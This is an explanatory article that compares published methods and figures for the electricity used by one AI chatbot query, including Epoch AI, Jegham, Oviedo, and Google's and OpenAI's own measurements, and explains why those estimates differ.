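Development energy can also be defined broadly or narrowly. In their paper for OpenAI, Chun and colleagues discuss spreading the energy of pretraining over queries, which is a narrower measure because it leaves out post-training and experiments. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh per message includes a share of "developing the model", a broader category, but he does not say how large that share is. His total is close to the 0.64 to 0.72 Wh per query for GPT-4o with all development compute included, but this is weak confirmation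 because both figures draw on Epoch AI's estimates.

Equal shares per query may also be unfair to light users. If a company instead divides development energy by tokens, a coding task that produces 5,000 tokens gets ten times the share of a 500-token reply. Programmers who leave agents running would then account for most of the training energy, and someone who asks a few short questions a day would account for very little.

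Fernandez and colleagues divide the footprint of making the hardware between training and inference by the fraction of a chip's working life that each takes up. If a chip spent one year of a five-year life on training, their method would assign a fifth of its manufacturing footprint to the models it trained. They describe the best way to divide this footprint as an open research problem.

These methods are useful for reporting a full footprint per query, but an analyst cannot use them to find the split between training and inference, because they require the energy used by each as an input.

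### The whole industry

The usual evidence for the industry-wide split is a forecast, such as the common claim that inference takes two thirds of AI computing in 2026. Even if that forecast was right, electricity use could divide differently, because chips draw different amounts of power in training and in inference.

Forecasts of data centre electricity use do not help much either. According to Fernandez and colleagues, analysts base them on expected chip shipments and hardware efficiency, without considering what the chips will be doing. The same H100 can both train models and answer queries, so we cannot tell from a count of chips how much of their time goes to each. The totals are also uncertain, with forecasts of annual growth in electricity demand differing by more than a factor of four.

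Surveys of companies can also mislead because a few developers do most of the large-scale training. For example, ten firms might each use 10 GWh a year on their own small models, with 95% going to inference, while one developer uses 400 GWh, with 40% going to inference. Ten of the eleven companies could truthfully report that inference takes more than 90% of their AI energy, even though it takes 51% of the combined total.

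An industry total also depends on which devices it includes. Desislavov and colleagues point out that AI models run on phones and in cars as well as in data centres. Developers train large models in data centres, so counting phones and cars adds energy almost entirely to the inference side. Their argument that inference must exceed training because models run so many times is most convincing for a total that includes every small model on every device. But it rests on plausibility, because they did not estimate how many inferences the world runs. They also warned that total energy could rise as more devices used AI, even if each inference became more efficient, just as the number of cars has grown while cars have become more efficient.

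## How do outsiders estimate the energy of one GPT-4o query?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, the type of chip that runs it or the number of queries that share a server. Outsiders therefore estimate the energy of a query from what they can see, such as the rated speed and power of Nvidia's chips, how fast replies arrive, and the performance of open models that anyone can test. Epoch AI estimated the 0.3 Wh used in the break-even calculations this way. When it published the estimate in February 2025, the commonly used figure was ten times higher.

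### The older figure of 3 Wh

The older figure, about 3 Wh, became known through de Vries's *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), a short commentary in *Joule*. De Vries, who founded the research company Digiconomist, reached it in two ways. One was to multiply Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had said in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. This treats a ratio of costs as a ratio of energy, and the search figure was already 14 years old.

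The other way started from a number of servers. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, had estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to run ChatGPT. They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, which makes 195 million responses a day. Each server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so the energy per response is

$$\frac{3{,}617 \times 6.5\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{195\ \text{million}} = \frac{564\ \text{MWh}}{195\ \text{million}} = 2.9\ \text{Wh}$$

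Patel and Ahmad had no count of the servers, so they calculated the number from a list of assumptions, which they invited readers to challenge. They assumed that the model had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and that the average response was 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is far longer than most chatbot replies. They also assumed a "sequence length" of 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI reads this as the length of the user's input, which would be far more than people usually type into a chatbot, but the phrase could also mean the most text the model can handle at once.

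De Vries described the result as "at most" 2.9 Wh because the calculation is based on every server running at full power all day. Patel and Ahmad had assumed the servers were idle half the time. In that case, if an idle server drew a third of its maximum power, the figure would fall to 1.9 Wh. The common claim that a ChatGPT query uses around 3 Wh leaves out the "at most."

The same commentary gives a higher range, 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per request, for a scenario in which Google answers every search with a language model. The upper end is the daily energy use of 512,821 servers divided by 9 billion searches a day. But Patel and Ahmad sized that fleet for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh again, so the 8.9 Wh comes from mismatched search counts. De Vries also cited the 4 Wh measured for BLOOM as support.

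Some of the tenfold drop from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh reflects real progress between early 2023 and early 2025, since the newer estimate assumes a model with fewer active parameters on more efficient chips. Epoch AI considers the length of the reply the most important difference. If energy rises in proportion to the arithmetic, cutting the reply from 2,000 tokens to 500 reduces energy by a factor of 4, and going from 175 billion parameters to 100 billion reduces it by a further 1.75, for a combined factor of 7.

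### Counting operations

Epoch AI began with the arithmetic that a chip has to do. To generate one token, the chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. The energy of a reply is then

$$E = \frac{T \times 2A}{F \times u} \times P \times p$$

where the fraction is the number of seconds one chip would need to write the reply by itself. The inputs are:

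| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Tokens in the reply | 500 |
| $A$ | Parameters active for each token | 100 billion |
| $F$ | Peak speed of an H100, in operations per second | 989 trillion |
| $u$ | Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved | 10% |
| $P$ | Maximum power per chip, with its share of the server and data centre | 1,500 W |
| $p$ | Share of that power drawn on average | 70% |

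The reply takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion operations, or $10^{14}$. The chip would finish in a tenth of a second at its peak speed, but it needs about one second at 10% of that speed. Running at 1,050 watts for one second uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh, which rounds to 0.3. Assuming perfect utilisation and full power would give only 0.04 Wh, so adjusting for realistic utilisation and power draw raises the estimate sevenfold.

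The chip's speed and maximum power are published, but the number of active parameters is a guess that depends on another guess, the model's total size. Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. The news site The Decoder reports that the researchers inferred the size from GPT-4o's speed of 100 to 150 tokens a second and its price of $10 per million tokens. For the energy calculation, Epoch AI took the top of the range, 400 billion, and assumed that GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In open models of this type, the active share ranges from about a twentieth to more than a quarter. A quarter of 400 billion gives the 100 billion in the table.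 If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them, the energy is half as much.

A medical paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider, appears to support the figure of 200 billion parameters. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that it lists GPT-4o at that size. But the same list gives about 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 400 billion, so its figures, including the one for GPT-4o, may be someone else's estimates.

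The 10% utilisation is the least certain input. Memory speed limits decode, so a chip achieves a smaller share of its peak speed when writing replies than the 30 to 50% typical of training. Epoch AI estimated this share from the prices companies charge for access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. Any company can download the model and sell access to it, so competition should keep prices close to costs. At full speed, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could generate a million tokens for about 22 cents. The average price was $3.50, more than ten times higher, which suggests that the chips run at roughly a tenth of full speed.

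The price evidence points to somewhat less energy than 0.3 Wh. The 22-cent figure is based on the assumption that the chip calculates with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed for GPT-4o. At $2 an hour, $3.50 pays for 1.75 hours of chip time, and a million Llama tokens need about $8.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The chip therefore performs 129 trillion operations a second, which is 6% of its 8-bit peak but 13% of its 16-bit peak. Using 13% in the formula gives 0.23 Wh for a GPT-4o reply. If the sellers were making a profit, their chips must have been faster still. But the price also covers hours when a rented chip is idle, so this method includes some idle time without listing it separately.

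To estimate power draw, Epoch AI relied on experiments by researchers at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, in which chips drew 60 to 80% of their rated power under a steady stream of requests. BLOOM's chips drew about 25%, but the cluster was handling only 558 requests an hour.

The 500-token reply is deliberately long. Replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged about 270 tokens, for which the formula gives 0.16 Wh. However, GPT-4o's replies to five questions from the Epoch AI author's own chat history averaged 540 tokens. The calculation leaves out the energy used to process the input, which is negligible for a typed message but substantial for a long document.

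### Timing the public interface

Jegham and colleagues started from the time a reply takes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis regularly sends test prompts to commercial models and records the delay before the first token and the speed of the tokens that follow. A model's time on a server, multiplied by the power it uses there, gives the energy:

$$E = \left(\frac{L}{S} + t_0\right) \times \left(P_{\text{GPU}}\,U_{\text{GPU}} + P_{\text{other}}\,U_{\text{other}}\right) \times \text{PUE}$$

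$L$ is the number of tokens in the reply, $S$ the speed in tokens per second and $t_0$ the delay before the first token. $P_{\text{GPU}}$ is the maximum power of the server's chips, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the maximum power of everything else in the server. Each $U$ is the fraction of the corresponding maximum power assigned to one query. With time in seconds and power in watts, the result is in joules, and dividing by 3,600 gives watt-hours.

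The fractions depend on two assumptions, that GPT-4o occupies all eight H100s in a server and that eight queries share them. Jegham and colleagues take the chips to be running at 45 to 60% of maximum power and the rest of the server at 50%. Dividing both by eight queries gives

$$U_{\text{GPU}} = \frac{45\text{–}60\%}{8} \approx 5.5\text{–}7.5\% \qquad\qquad U_{\text{other}} = \frac{50\%}{8} = 6.25\%$$

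The eight chips together are rated at 5.6 of the server's 10.2 kilowatts. One query's share is therefore 0.31 to 0.42 kilowatts for the chips and 0.29 for everything else, which comes to about 0.65 kilowatts in total at the middle of the range. The data centre's PUE of 1.12 raises this to 0.73 kilowatts.

For a short query, with 100 tokens of input and 300 of output, the published result is 0.42 Wh (the abstract of the first version gives 0.43). Working backwards, this corresponds to a little over two seconds:

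$$0.65\ \text{kW} \times 1.12 \times 2.07\ \text{s} = 1.5\ \text{kJ} = 0.42\ \text{Wh}$$

Generating a 300-token reply in 2.07 seconds requires at least 145 tokens a second, near the top of the range that The Decoder reports for GPT-4o. At 100 tokens a second, generating the reply alone would take three seconds and use about 0.6 Wh.

The estimate rises to 1.2 Wh for 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, or about six seconds of the same share. For 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, it is 2.9 Wh, or about 14 seconds. Jegham and colleagues' first version gave only 1.8 Wh for this longer query, or about nine seconds.

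Speed varies from one test to the next, so the researchers repeat the calculation with 10,000 random draws and report an average and a spread. For the short query, the paper's first version gives a standard deviation of 0.13 Wh. That spread is much narrower than the real uncertainty, because every draw uses the same eight-chip server and batch size of eight. If OpenAI in fact runs batches of thirty, the spread does not include the resulting error.

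The evidence for a batch of eight is indirect. Jegham and colleagues chose that number because most commercial models start to reply within a second, and earlier studies found delays of that length with batches of 4 to 16. But Mytton describes serving systems that separate reading prompts from writing replies so that engineers can optimise each. A service built this way could start replies promptly and still write them in larger batches.

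The delay that outsiders measure also includes time the message spends travelling over the internet or waiting in a queue, when no chip is processing it. This makes the energy estimate too high, though only slightly if the extra time totals a fraction of a second.

### Can response speed identify the chips?

Outsiders cannot see which chips process a query. Jegham and colleagues assumed GPT-4o ran on H100s or the similar H200s because OpenAI had acquired large numbers of them. For GPT-4, they relied on reports that OpenAI used A100s, including one from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Ahmad's estimate. They assumed GPT-4 Turbo also ran on A100s, partly because its replies were slow.

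GPT-4o mini generated text 60% more slowly than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own interface, but only 27% more slowly on Azure. Jegham and colleagues expected a smaller model to be at least as fast as a larger one on the same chips, so they concluded that OpenAI was running GPT-4o mini on A100s and Azure was running it on H100s.

They checked this with Tukey's test, which identifies groups whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. They compared the energy per query on Azure, assuming H100s, with that on OpenAI's interface, assuming first A100s and then H100s. Both comparisons showed a significant difference for replies of 1,000 tokens or more, and they took this as support for the A100 assumption.

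The test cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers calculated the energy figures by multiplying reply times by the power of whichever chip they assumed, rather than measuring energy. When both services are assumed to use H100s, the power is the same, so any difference in energy comes only from the difference in speed. The test confirms that Azure was faster, which was already known. It would have given the same result if OpenAI had been using H100s and running them differently.

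Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation for GPT-4o mini's slow replies. A company can serve a model more cheaply by generating text more slowly, in larger batches. GPT-4o mini cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-4o, and its replies may have been slower in exchange for the lower price. If so, the slow replies suggest low energy use rather than the extra 20% that Jegham and colleagues estimate for long queries.

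In their formula, the estimate for GPT-4o mini is high because its replies take longer and the batch stays at eight. Older chips are not the main reason for that 20%, since the fractions they assign to a model of its assumed size put one query's share of an A100 server's power at about 0.32 kilowatts, compared with about 0.35 for an H100 server.

The assumed size of GPT-4o mini is also doubtful. Jegham and colleagues place it among models with 40 to 70 billion parameters, which they assume run on four chips, but the Microsoft list that Kellogg found puts it at 8 billion. Under Jegham and colleagues' scheme, a model that small would run on one chip and use about a quarter of the energy at the same speed.

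Counts of OpenAI's hardware do not settle the question either. A report quoted by Willison (2024) said about 290,000 chips powered ChatGPT in July 2024, but it gave the total as the "equivalent" of A100s, so it is unclear how many were newer models.

This problem affects the GPT-4o estimate less than the GPT-4o mini estimate. If we assume GPT-4o runs on an A100 server instead, and use the researchers' power fractions for large models on those chips, one query's share of the power is still about 0.65 kilowatts. For a given reply time, the formula therefore gives almost the same energy on either chip. The guess about batch size affects the estimate far more.

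### Measuring a whole server's output

Oviedo and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Joule* in 2026, avoid guessing the batch size. They divide the power of a busy server by the number of tokens it generates each second for all its users, then multiply by the length of the reply:

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{server}} \times \text{PUE}}{S_{\text{server}}} \times L$$

Here $S_{\text{server}}$ is the speed of the whole server, which is much higher than the speed one user sees.

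Nobody outside OpenAI can measure $S_{\text{server}}$ for GPT-4o, so the Microsoft team used open models, with published speeds from tests on H100 servers handling many requests at once. In one test, an eight-chip server running Llama 3.1 405B generated 3,662 tokens a second in reply to 500-token prompts. The speed depends on the length of the input and the output, so they fitted a curve for each model:

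$$\log S_{\text{server}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log L_{\text{in}} + \beta_2 \log L_{\text{out}}$$

They capped the predicted speed at the fastest speed observed in the tests. They then simulated 10,000 queries, with a median reply length of 300 tokens, and calculated the energy each query used. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

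That result comes from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. A simplified calculation, which assumes that the server and its cooling together draw 10 kilowatts, shows how much the models differ. At 3,662 tokens a second, Llama 3.1 405B uses 2.7 joules per token, or 0.23 Wh for a 300-token reply. Nemotron Ultra generates 5,200 tokens a second, which gives 0.16 Wh. DeepSeek-R1 generates only about 1,300, which gives 0.6 Wh or more. The choice of stand-in for GPT-4o can therefore move the estimate across almost the whole published range, even when the reply length is fixed.

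The models may also be too large to be good stand-ins for GPT-4o. Mytton gives GPT-4o as an example of a model with more than 200 billion parameters, but Epoch AI's central estimate is 200 billion, and all three models in the group are bigger. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 70B generated about 14,600 tokens a second, so at 10 kilowatts a 300-token reply would use less than 0.06 Wh. If GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters or fewer for each token, the amount of arithmetic it does is closer to Llama 3.1 70B's than to Llama 3.1 405B's, and 0.31 Wh may be well above its real figure.

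Two other choices lower the estimate. The tests kept the server full of requests, so they leave out idle time. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, networking and reserve machines, but only when they calculate the total for a billion queries a day. Adding it here would raise the 0.31 Wh estimate to about 0.41 Wh. The main calculation also ignores the user's input. In a separate test, adding a 500-token prompt changed the median by 6.5% or less.

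### Is the agreement near 0.3 Wh independent confirmation?

The published results for an ordinary query, 0.3, 0.42 and 0.31 Wh, look like three measurements of the same quantity. But they refer to replies of different lengths. Epoch AI's reply has 500 tokens, and the others have 300. Dividing each result by its reply length puts them on the same footing:

| Estimate | Reply length | Published result | Energy per token | Energy for 300 tokens |
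|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 500 tokens | 0.3 Wh | 2.1 J | 0.18 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues | 300 tokens | 0.42 Wh | 5.0 J | 0.42 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 300 tokens (median) | 0.31 Wh | 3.7 J | 0.31 Wh |

For the same reply, the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. The estimates of 0.3 and 0.31 Wh assume replies of different lengths, and they differ by a factor of about 1.7 when adjusted to the same length.

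The server speeds behind the two estimates are also similar by coincidence. Epoch AI assumes a model that needs 200 billion operations per token, on chips that perform 99 trillion operations a second. An eight-chip server would then produce about 3,960 tokens a second, close to the 3,662 in the test of Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama needs about 810 billion operations per token, and the chips in that test performed about 370 trillion a second. Epoch AI's assumed model needs about a quarter as many operations per token, and its chips run at about a quarter of the speed, so the two differences nearly cancel.

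They may not cancel for GPT-4o. A model of Epoch AI's assumed size, on chips as busy as those in the Llama test, would use 0.08 Wh for a 500-token reply. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, on chips at 10% utilisation, would use 1.2 Wh. Epoch AI considers anything from about 0.1 to 4 Wh possible under other assumptions.

The estimates also share evidence. All of them assume that GPT-4o runs on eight-chip H100 servers or close equivalents. More importantly, two of them depend on how fast GPT-4o replies. Jegham and colleagues use the speed directly, and Epoch AI's parameter count rests partly on it, since a model that writes quickly is probably small. If OpenAI made GPT-4o fast by running small batches, which uses a lot of energy per query, both estimates would be too low, even if they agreed closely. Epoch AI would mistake the speed for a sign of a small model. Jegham and colleagues would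 measure short reply times and divide the server's power among eight queries when fewer were sharing it.

The server tests do not depend on GPT-4o's speed, so they provide the most independent evidence of the three, though about other models. They also suggest that a batch of eight may be too small. A server that generates about 3,700 tokens a second, and gives each user the 100 to 150 a second that GPT-4o's users saw, is writing 25 to 37 replies at once. Dividing its power among that many queries would lower the 0.42 Wh estimate considerably. However, tests that aim for the greatest total output usually make each user wait longer, so a service that promises quick replies may not reach 3,700 tokens a second with a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

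Together, the methods are much better at ruling out 3 Wh than at distinguishing 0.2 Wh from 0.4 Wh. To use 3 Wh on a 500-token reply, a server drawing 10 kilowatts would have to generate only about 460 tokens a second. At GPT-4o's speed, that means eight of the most expensive chips on the market would serve only three to five users at once. A service as busy as ChatGPT has a strong incentive to serve more, and the tests show that the same hardware can produce eight times as many tokens with a model at least as large as GPT-4o is thought to be. Mytton notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query. That figure is within the range of the outside estimates and did not depend on guessing how many parameters GPT-4o has.

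## What have companies and test laboratories measured?

Altman published his 0.34 Wh figure in June 2025, in a post on his personal blog. Google published a measurement of its Gemini assistant two months later, and researchers at OpenAI published one for ChatGPT and Codex in December 2026. Companies can measure the energy use of their own servers, but outsiders can't repeat those measurements. Anyone can rerun the tests that researchers do on open models, but the researchers have to guess how busy a commercial server would be.

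### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues calculated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used a little over half of that.

They began by listing every model that the Gemini app uses, including the supporting models that classify prompts and route them. An outsider who tests a single open model misses the energy of these helpers. For each model, the researchers identified the machines assigned to it. They recorded each machine's average power $P$ in every hour, the time $t$ for which it was assigned to the model, and how much of that time it spent idle. A model's total energy is the sum over all machines and hours:

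$$E_{\text{total}} = \sum P \times t \times \text{PUE}$$

From this they subtracted the cooling and power losses and the energy used by idle machines. They divided the remaining energy, used by machines at work, between the chips and the rest of the server according to the power each draws.

Google's researchers divide each model's total energy use by the number of prompts it answered to get its average energy per prompt. They then rank the models from lowest to highest average, count prompts along the ranking until they reach half of all prompts, and report the average of the model they have reached. Google calls this figure the "median", but it is a different measure from the median energy of individual prompts.

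Suppose a light model answers 30% of prompts at an average of 0.1 Wh each, a main model answers 50% at 0.24 Wh, and a heavy model answers 20% at 2 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh because the halfway point falls within the main model's prompts, and it would be the same if the heavy model used 20 Wh per prompt. Long prompts to the main model raise that model's average, so the figure may be higher than the true median of individual prompts.

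The method can also make the median change suddenly. If the light model's share of prompts grew from 49% to 51%, the reported median would drop from 0.24 to 0.1 Wh, although neither model had become more efficient. The 33-fold fall in the median that Google reported for the year to May 2025 could therefore partly reflect a change in the mix of models.

It is also unclear how much text a median prompt involves. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), a blog post that estimates the energy of a much heavier kind of use, raises the question of what the "median query" in these disclosures is. Elsworth and colleagues explain how they find the median but do not report the length of the prompt or the reply. At the 2.1 joules per token implied by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, 0.24 Wh is enough for a reply of about 410 tokens, and at the 5 joules implied by Jegham and colleagues' estimate,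 about 170. Without the lengths, we can't tell whether Google's models are efficient or its users' questions are short.

Elsworth and colleagues exclude the internet connection, users' devices, training, data storage, and networking inside the data centre, which they estimate is negligible for a text prompt. They leave training to future work, and lack of control cannot be the reason, since Google controls its own training.

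### OpenAI's two figures

Altman wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", or about what an efficient light bulb uses in a couple of minutes. The comparison is correct for a 10-watt bulb, which uses 0.33 Wh in two minutes, but Altman did not explain where the 0.34 came from. *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, a post on Mytton's blog, welcomed having "a real number" that might end the overestimates, but noted that much was missing from it. Elsworth and colleagues consider it impossible to compare the figure with other estimates because Altman gave neither a method nor a system boundary.

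Altman did not say what the 0.34 Wh figure includes. If it covers only the working chips, Google's multiplier of 1.72 would put the total at about 0.58 Wh. If it already covers everything, the chips would account for about 0.2 Wh. We also don't know which models and products Altman included, or whether "average" meant a mean.

OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page aimed partly at teachers and students, said that claims of 3 Wh per query were often based on "speculation and outdated assumptions", while acknowledging that the company had not yet published its own energy benchmarks. The criticism of the 3 Wh figure was fair, but OpenAI gave readers no better-documented figure to use instead.

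Chun and colleagues supplied the documentation in December 2026. They took 0.1% of ChatGPT and Codex queries from July 2026, including text, image and audio requests, and traced each one to the servers that processed it. OpenAI rents space in other companies' data centres, so the researchers combined hourly measurements of chip energy with records from the cloud providers that run the buildings. They then assigned each query a share of the electricity, and the median share was 0.33 Wh.

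The boundary is slightly wider than Google's. It includes ordinary processors, memory, networking, cooling, electrical losses, and machines that were idle or unavailable.

ChatGPT was already receiving 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a 0.1% sample would contain about 2.5 million a day, enough to make chance variation tiny. A bigger concern is that the data centre records come from only three cloud providers, which together account for more than a quarter of OpenAI's inference capacity, and conditions elsewhere may differ. If the covered sites handled a quarter of the queries at an average of 0.4 Wh, and the other sites averaged 0.6 Wh, the true average would be 0.55 Wh. The true average could equally be lower than the estimate, for instance if OpenAI's newest and most efficient chips were mostly at the other sites.

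The median also depends on how the researchers divide a server's energy among queries. Suppose a server uses 5 Wh to answer ten queries, and one of them produces ten times as many tokens as each of the others. If the researchers divide the energy equally, the median is 0.5 Wh. If they divide it in proportion to tokens, nine queries get 0.26 Wh each and the long one gets 2.6 Wh, so the median falls to 0.26 Wh.

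Combining ChatGPT with Codex makes the median harder to interpret, because a Codex task can involve many model calls while a ChatGPT message often needs only one. If ChatGPT messages greatly outnumber Codex tasks, which seems likely, the median is close to that for ChatGPT alone and gives almost no information about Codex.

Altman's 0.34 Wh and Chun and colleagues' later 0.33 Wh are not directly comparable, so they do not show whether energy per query changed over the year. Altman gave an average and the later figure is a median, so the average in July 2026 was probably above 0.33 Wh. The mix of products and models had also changed. The two numbers could be almost equal even if simple messages had come to use much less energy and demanding ones had become more common.

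The companies' television comparisons assume sets that draw different amounts of power. Elsworth and colleagues equate 0.24 Wh with just under nine seconds of television, assuming a 100-watt set. Chun and colleagues equate 0.33 Wh with about 15 seconds, which implies a set of about 80 watts. At Google's assumed 100 watts, OpenAI's median query would equal 12 seconds. Someone comparing nine seconds with 15 would think the OpenAI query used about 70% more energy, when the difference is less than 40%.

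### Laboratory tests on open models

Laboratories measure the energy use of chips directly, and the chips' own sensors or the server's meters are usually accurate enough. Results differ mostly because laboratories run the machines at different loads.

The 4 Wh per request measured for BLOOM is the clearest historical case. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat ran the model for 18 days on several A100 chips, without batching, and recorded the energy used by the chips, processors and memory. The cluster handled 558 requests an hour, so it drew an average of 2.2 kilowatts while usually serving one person at a time. This was a good measurement for a research service with few users, but a poor guide to the energy use of a commercial chatbot.

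Samsi and colleagues got a very different result in 2023, when they tested Meta's original LLaMA models on chips they kept busy. Elsworth and colleagues give that result as about 0.3 Wh per response for the 65-billion-parameter version. The figure covers only the chips, which were an older type than the H100, and the model was less than half the size of BLOOM, so its closeness to the usual number is only weak confirmation. Google's multiplier would raise the 0.3 Wh figure to about 0.5 Wh.

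Two current test programmes show the effect of load more directly. AI Energy Score gives models star ratings so that buyers can compare them. To keep the comparison simple, its designers run every model on the same Nvidia H100 chips and process one request at a time. ML.ENERGY, an earlier benchmark by Chung and colleagues, is meant to copy a working service, with varying batch sizes and a steady load.

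Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurement programmes' estimates for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters differed sixfold. One was about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and the other about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour). The paper's text does not name the programmes, but only AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY are recent enough to have tested Llama 3.1. The higher energy figure is presumably from AI Energy Score, which processes requests one at a time. Oviedo and colleagues' server data imply less than 0.06 Wh for a 300-token reply from the same model on a fully loaded machine. Estimates therefore range over a factor of about 30, even though anyone can download the model and its size and the chips used are known. Reply lengths explain some of that range, but load probably explains most of it.

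Testing with a fixed batch of one is a reasonable way to compare how much energy two models need for the same task, but not to estimate what a chatbot company's servers consume. Methods also differ in how they account for the rest of the data centre. The AI Energy Score project suggests adding 30% for the server and multiplying by a PUE of 1.2, which comes to 1.56 times the chips' energy. MIT Technology Review doubled ML.ENERGY's results. Google's measured multiplier of 1.72 falls between the two.

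### How CLEER estimates closed models

Laboratories can't meter GPT or Claude directly because their developers don't release them for others to run. Sustainable AI Group tries to get around this with CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The September 2026 version is part laboratory test and part outside estimate.

The group first tests open models on known hardware and measures how the power draw changes with the workload. It has processed over 425 million tokens in more than 2,400 test runs. The group then observes how a closed model performs, finds the open models that come closest, and uses the power curves of these proxies to estimate the closed model's energy per token.

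In a simplified example, a closed model performs between two open models that use 2 and 3 joules per token. CLEER would estimate that the closed model also uses 2 to 3 joules per token, or 0.28 to 0.42 Wh for a 500-token reply. A range is more appropriate than a single number because a model's hardware and batch size can't be inferred from its performance with certainty.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the open proxy matches the closed model. Google runs Gemini partly on chips of its own design, and an open model on other chips might perform similarly but draw quite different power. If the comparison includes reply speed, CLEER has the same problem Jegham and colleagues had with GPT-4o mini, because a company can make a small model slow by serving it in large batches. CLEER has better evidence than most outside estimates about how much power a server draws under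 different loads, but whether the closed model's server runs under the same load as the proxy's is still a guess.

CLEER converts energy per token into the energy of standard sessions, taken from public records of chatbot conversations and coding-agent work. Every model gets the same number of tokens, so a user can compare how efficiently models process text, but the comparison leaves out that some models write much more than others. If two models both use 2 joules per token, and one answers a question in 300 tokens while the other takes 900, CLEER's standard session would give both the same energy, although the second answer uses three times as much. A session can also contain many messages, so CLEER's session figures are not directly comparable with Google's or OpenAI's figures per query.

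CLEER's default settings also raise its results. Like Google, CLEER includes host servers, idle capacity and cooling, but changing only the PUE to CLEER's default of 1.45 would raise the estimate for Google's median prompt from 0.24 Wh to 0.32 Wh, close to OpenAI's figure.

### The figures side by side

In the table, "whole service" means the figure includes chips, servers, idle machines and cooling. The figures for Llama 3.1 were converted from prompts per kilowatt-hour, assuming the lower result is ML.ENERGY's.

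| Measurement | What it includes | Statistic | Requests | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, May 2025 | Whole service | Median, from averages for each model | Text only | 0.24 Wh |
| Altman on ChatGPT, June 2025 | Not stated | "Average" | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, July 2026 | Whole service, with networking | Median | Text, image and audio | 0.33 Wh |
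| BLOOM, 2022 | Chips, processors and memory | Average over 18 days | Text, no batching | 4 Wh |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | Chips | Approximate, per response | Text, busy chips | 0.3 Wh |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | Chips | Per prompt | Text, one at a time | 1.7 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 70B | Chips | Per prompt at steady load | Text, in batches | 0.28 Wh |
| CLEER, September 2026 | Whole service, estimated | Range for each model | Standard chat and coding sessions | Varies by model |

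Only Google's and OpenAI's 2026 figures describe a real commercial service with a stated measurement boundary, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to reproduce.

### Criticisms and the companies' answers

Critics object that the companies decide what to count. Mytton complains that OpenAI, Mistral and Google used different boundaries, workloads and units, which makes their disclosures, though useful, hard to compare. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, objects that Google's water estimate leaves out the water that power plants use.

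Google responds that its energy boundary is wider than the usual one and that it chose the less flattering result. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, describe a chips-only figure of 0.10 Wh as "an optimistic scenario at best". They could have advertised that figure and cited laboratory tests with the same boundary. Elsworth and colleagues also want other companies to adopt their method, which would remove much of Mytton's objection. OpenAI's researchers have partly done so for electricity, and they do estimate the water used by power plants.

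The choice of statistic has also drawn complaints. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* contrasts the "reassuringly small numbers" given to consumers with forecasts that AI data centres will use around 12% of US electricity by 2030. Elsworth and colleagues' reason for preferring the median is a good one for readers who want to know how much energy an ordinary question uses. But it doesn't help readers who want the total, and Google's paper doesn't report a mean. OpenAI's paper is more useful here because Chun and colleagues report averages and 90th percentiles as well as medians.

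Neither company gives outsiders a good way to check its figures. Google says in a footnote to its blog post that no independent third party has verified the data. Its detailed published method lets readers find problems, such as the way the median is built, but they cannot check the power readings or the prompt counts. Some of OpenAI's data comes from cloud providers, but they are its suppliers and have no obvious reason to act as auditors. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How much water and electricity does AI use?*, includes a section on what the company still doesn't know.

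Legislation could force companies to disclose more, but Becker (2026) reports in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* that AI companies are fighting a proposal to make them disclose water use. Disclosure of electricity use per query is voluntary, so a company can publish only in years when its figures are good.

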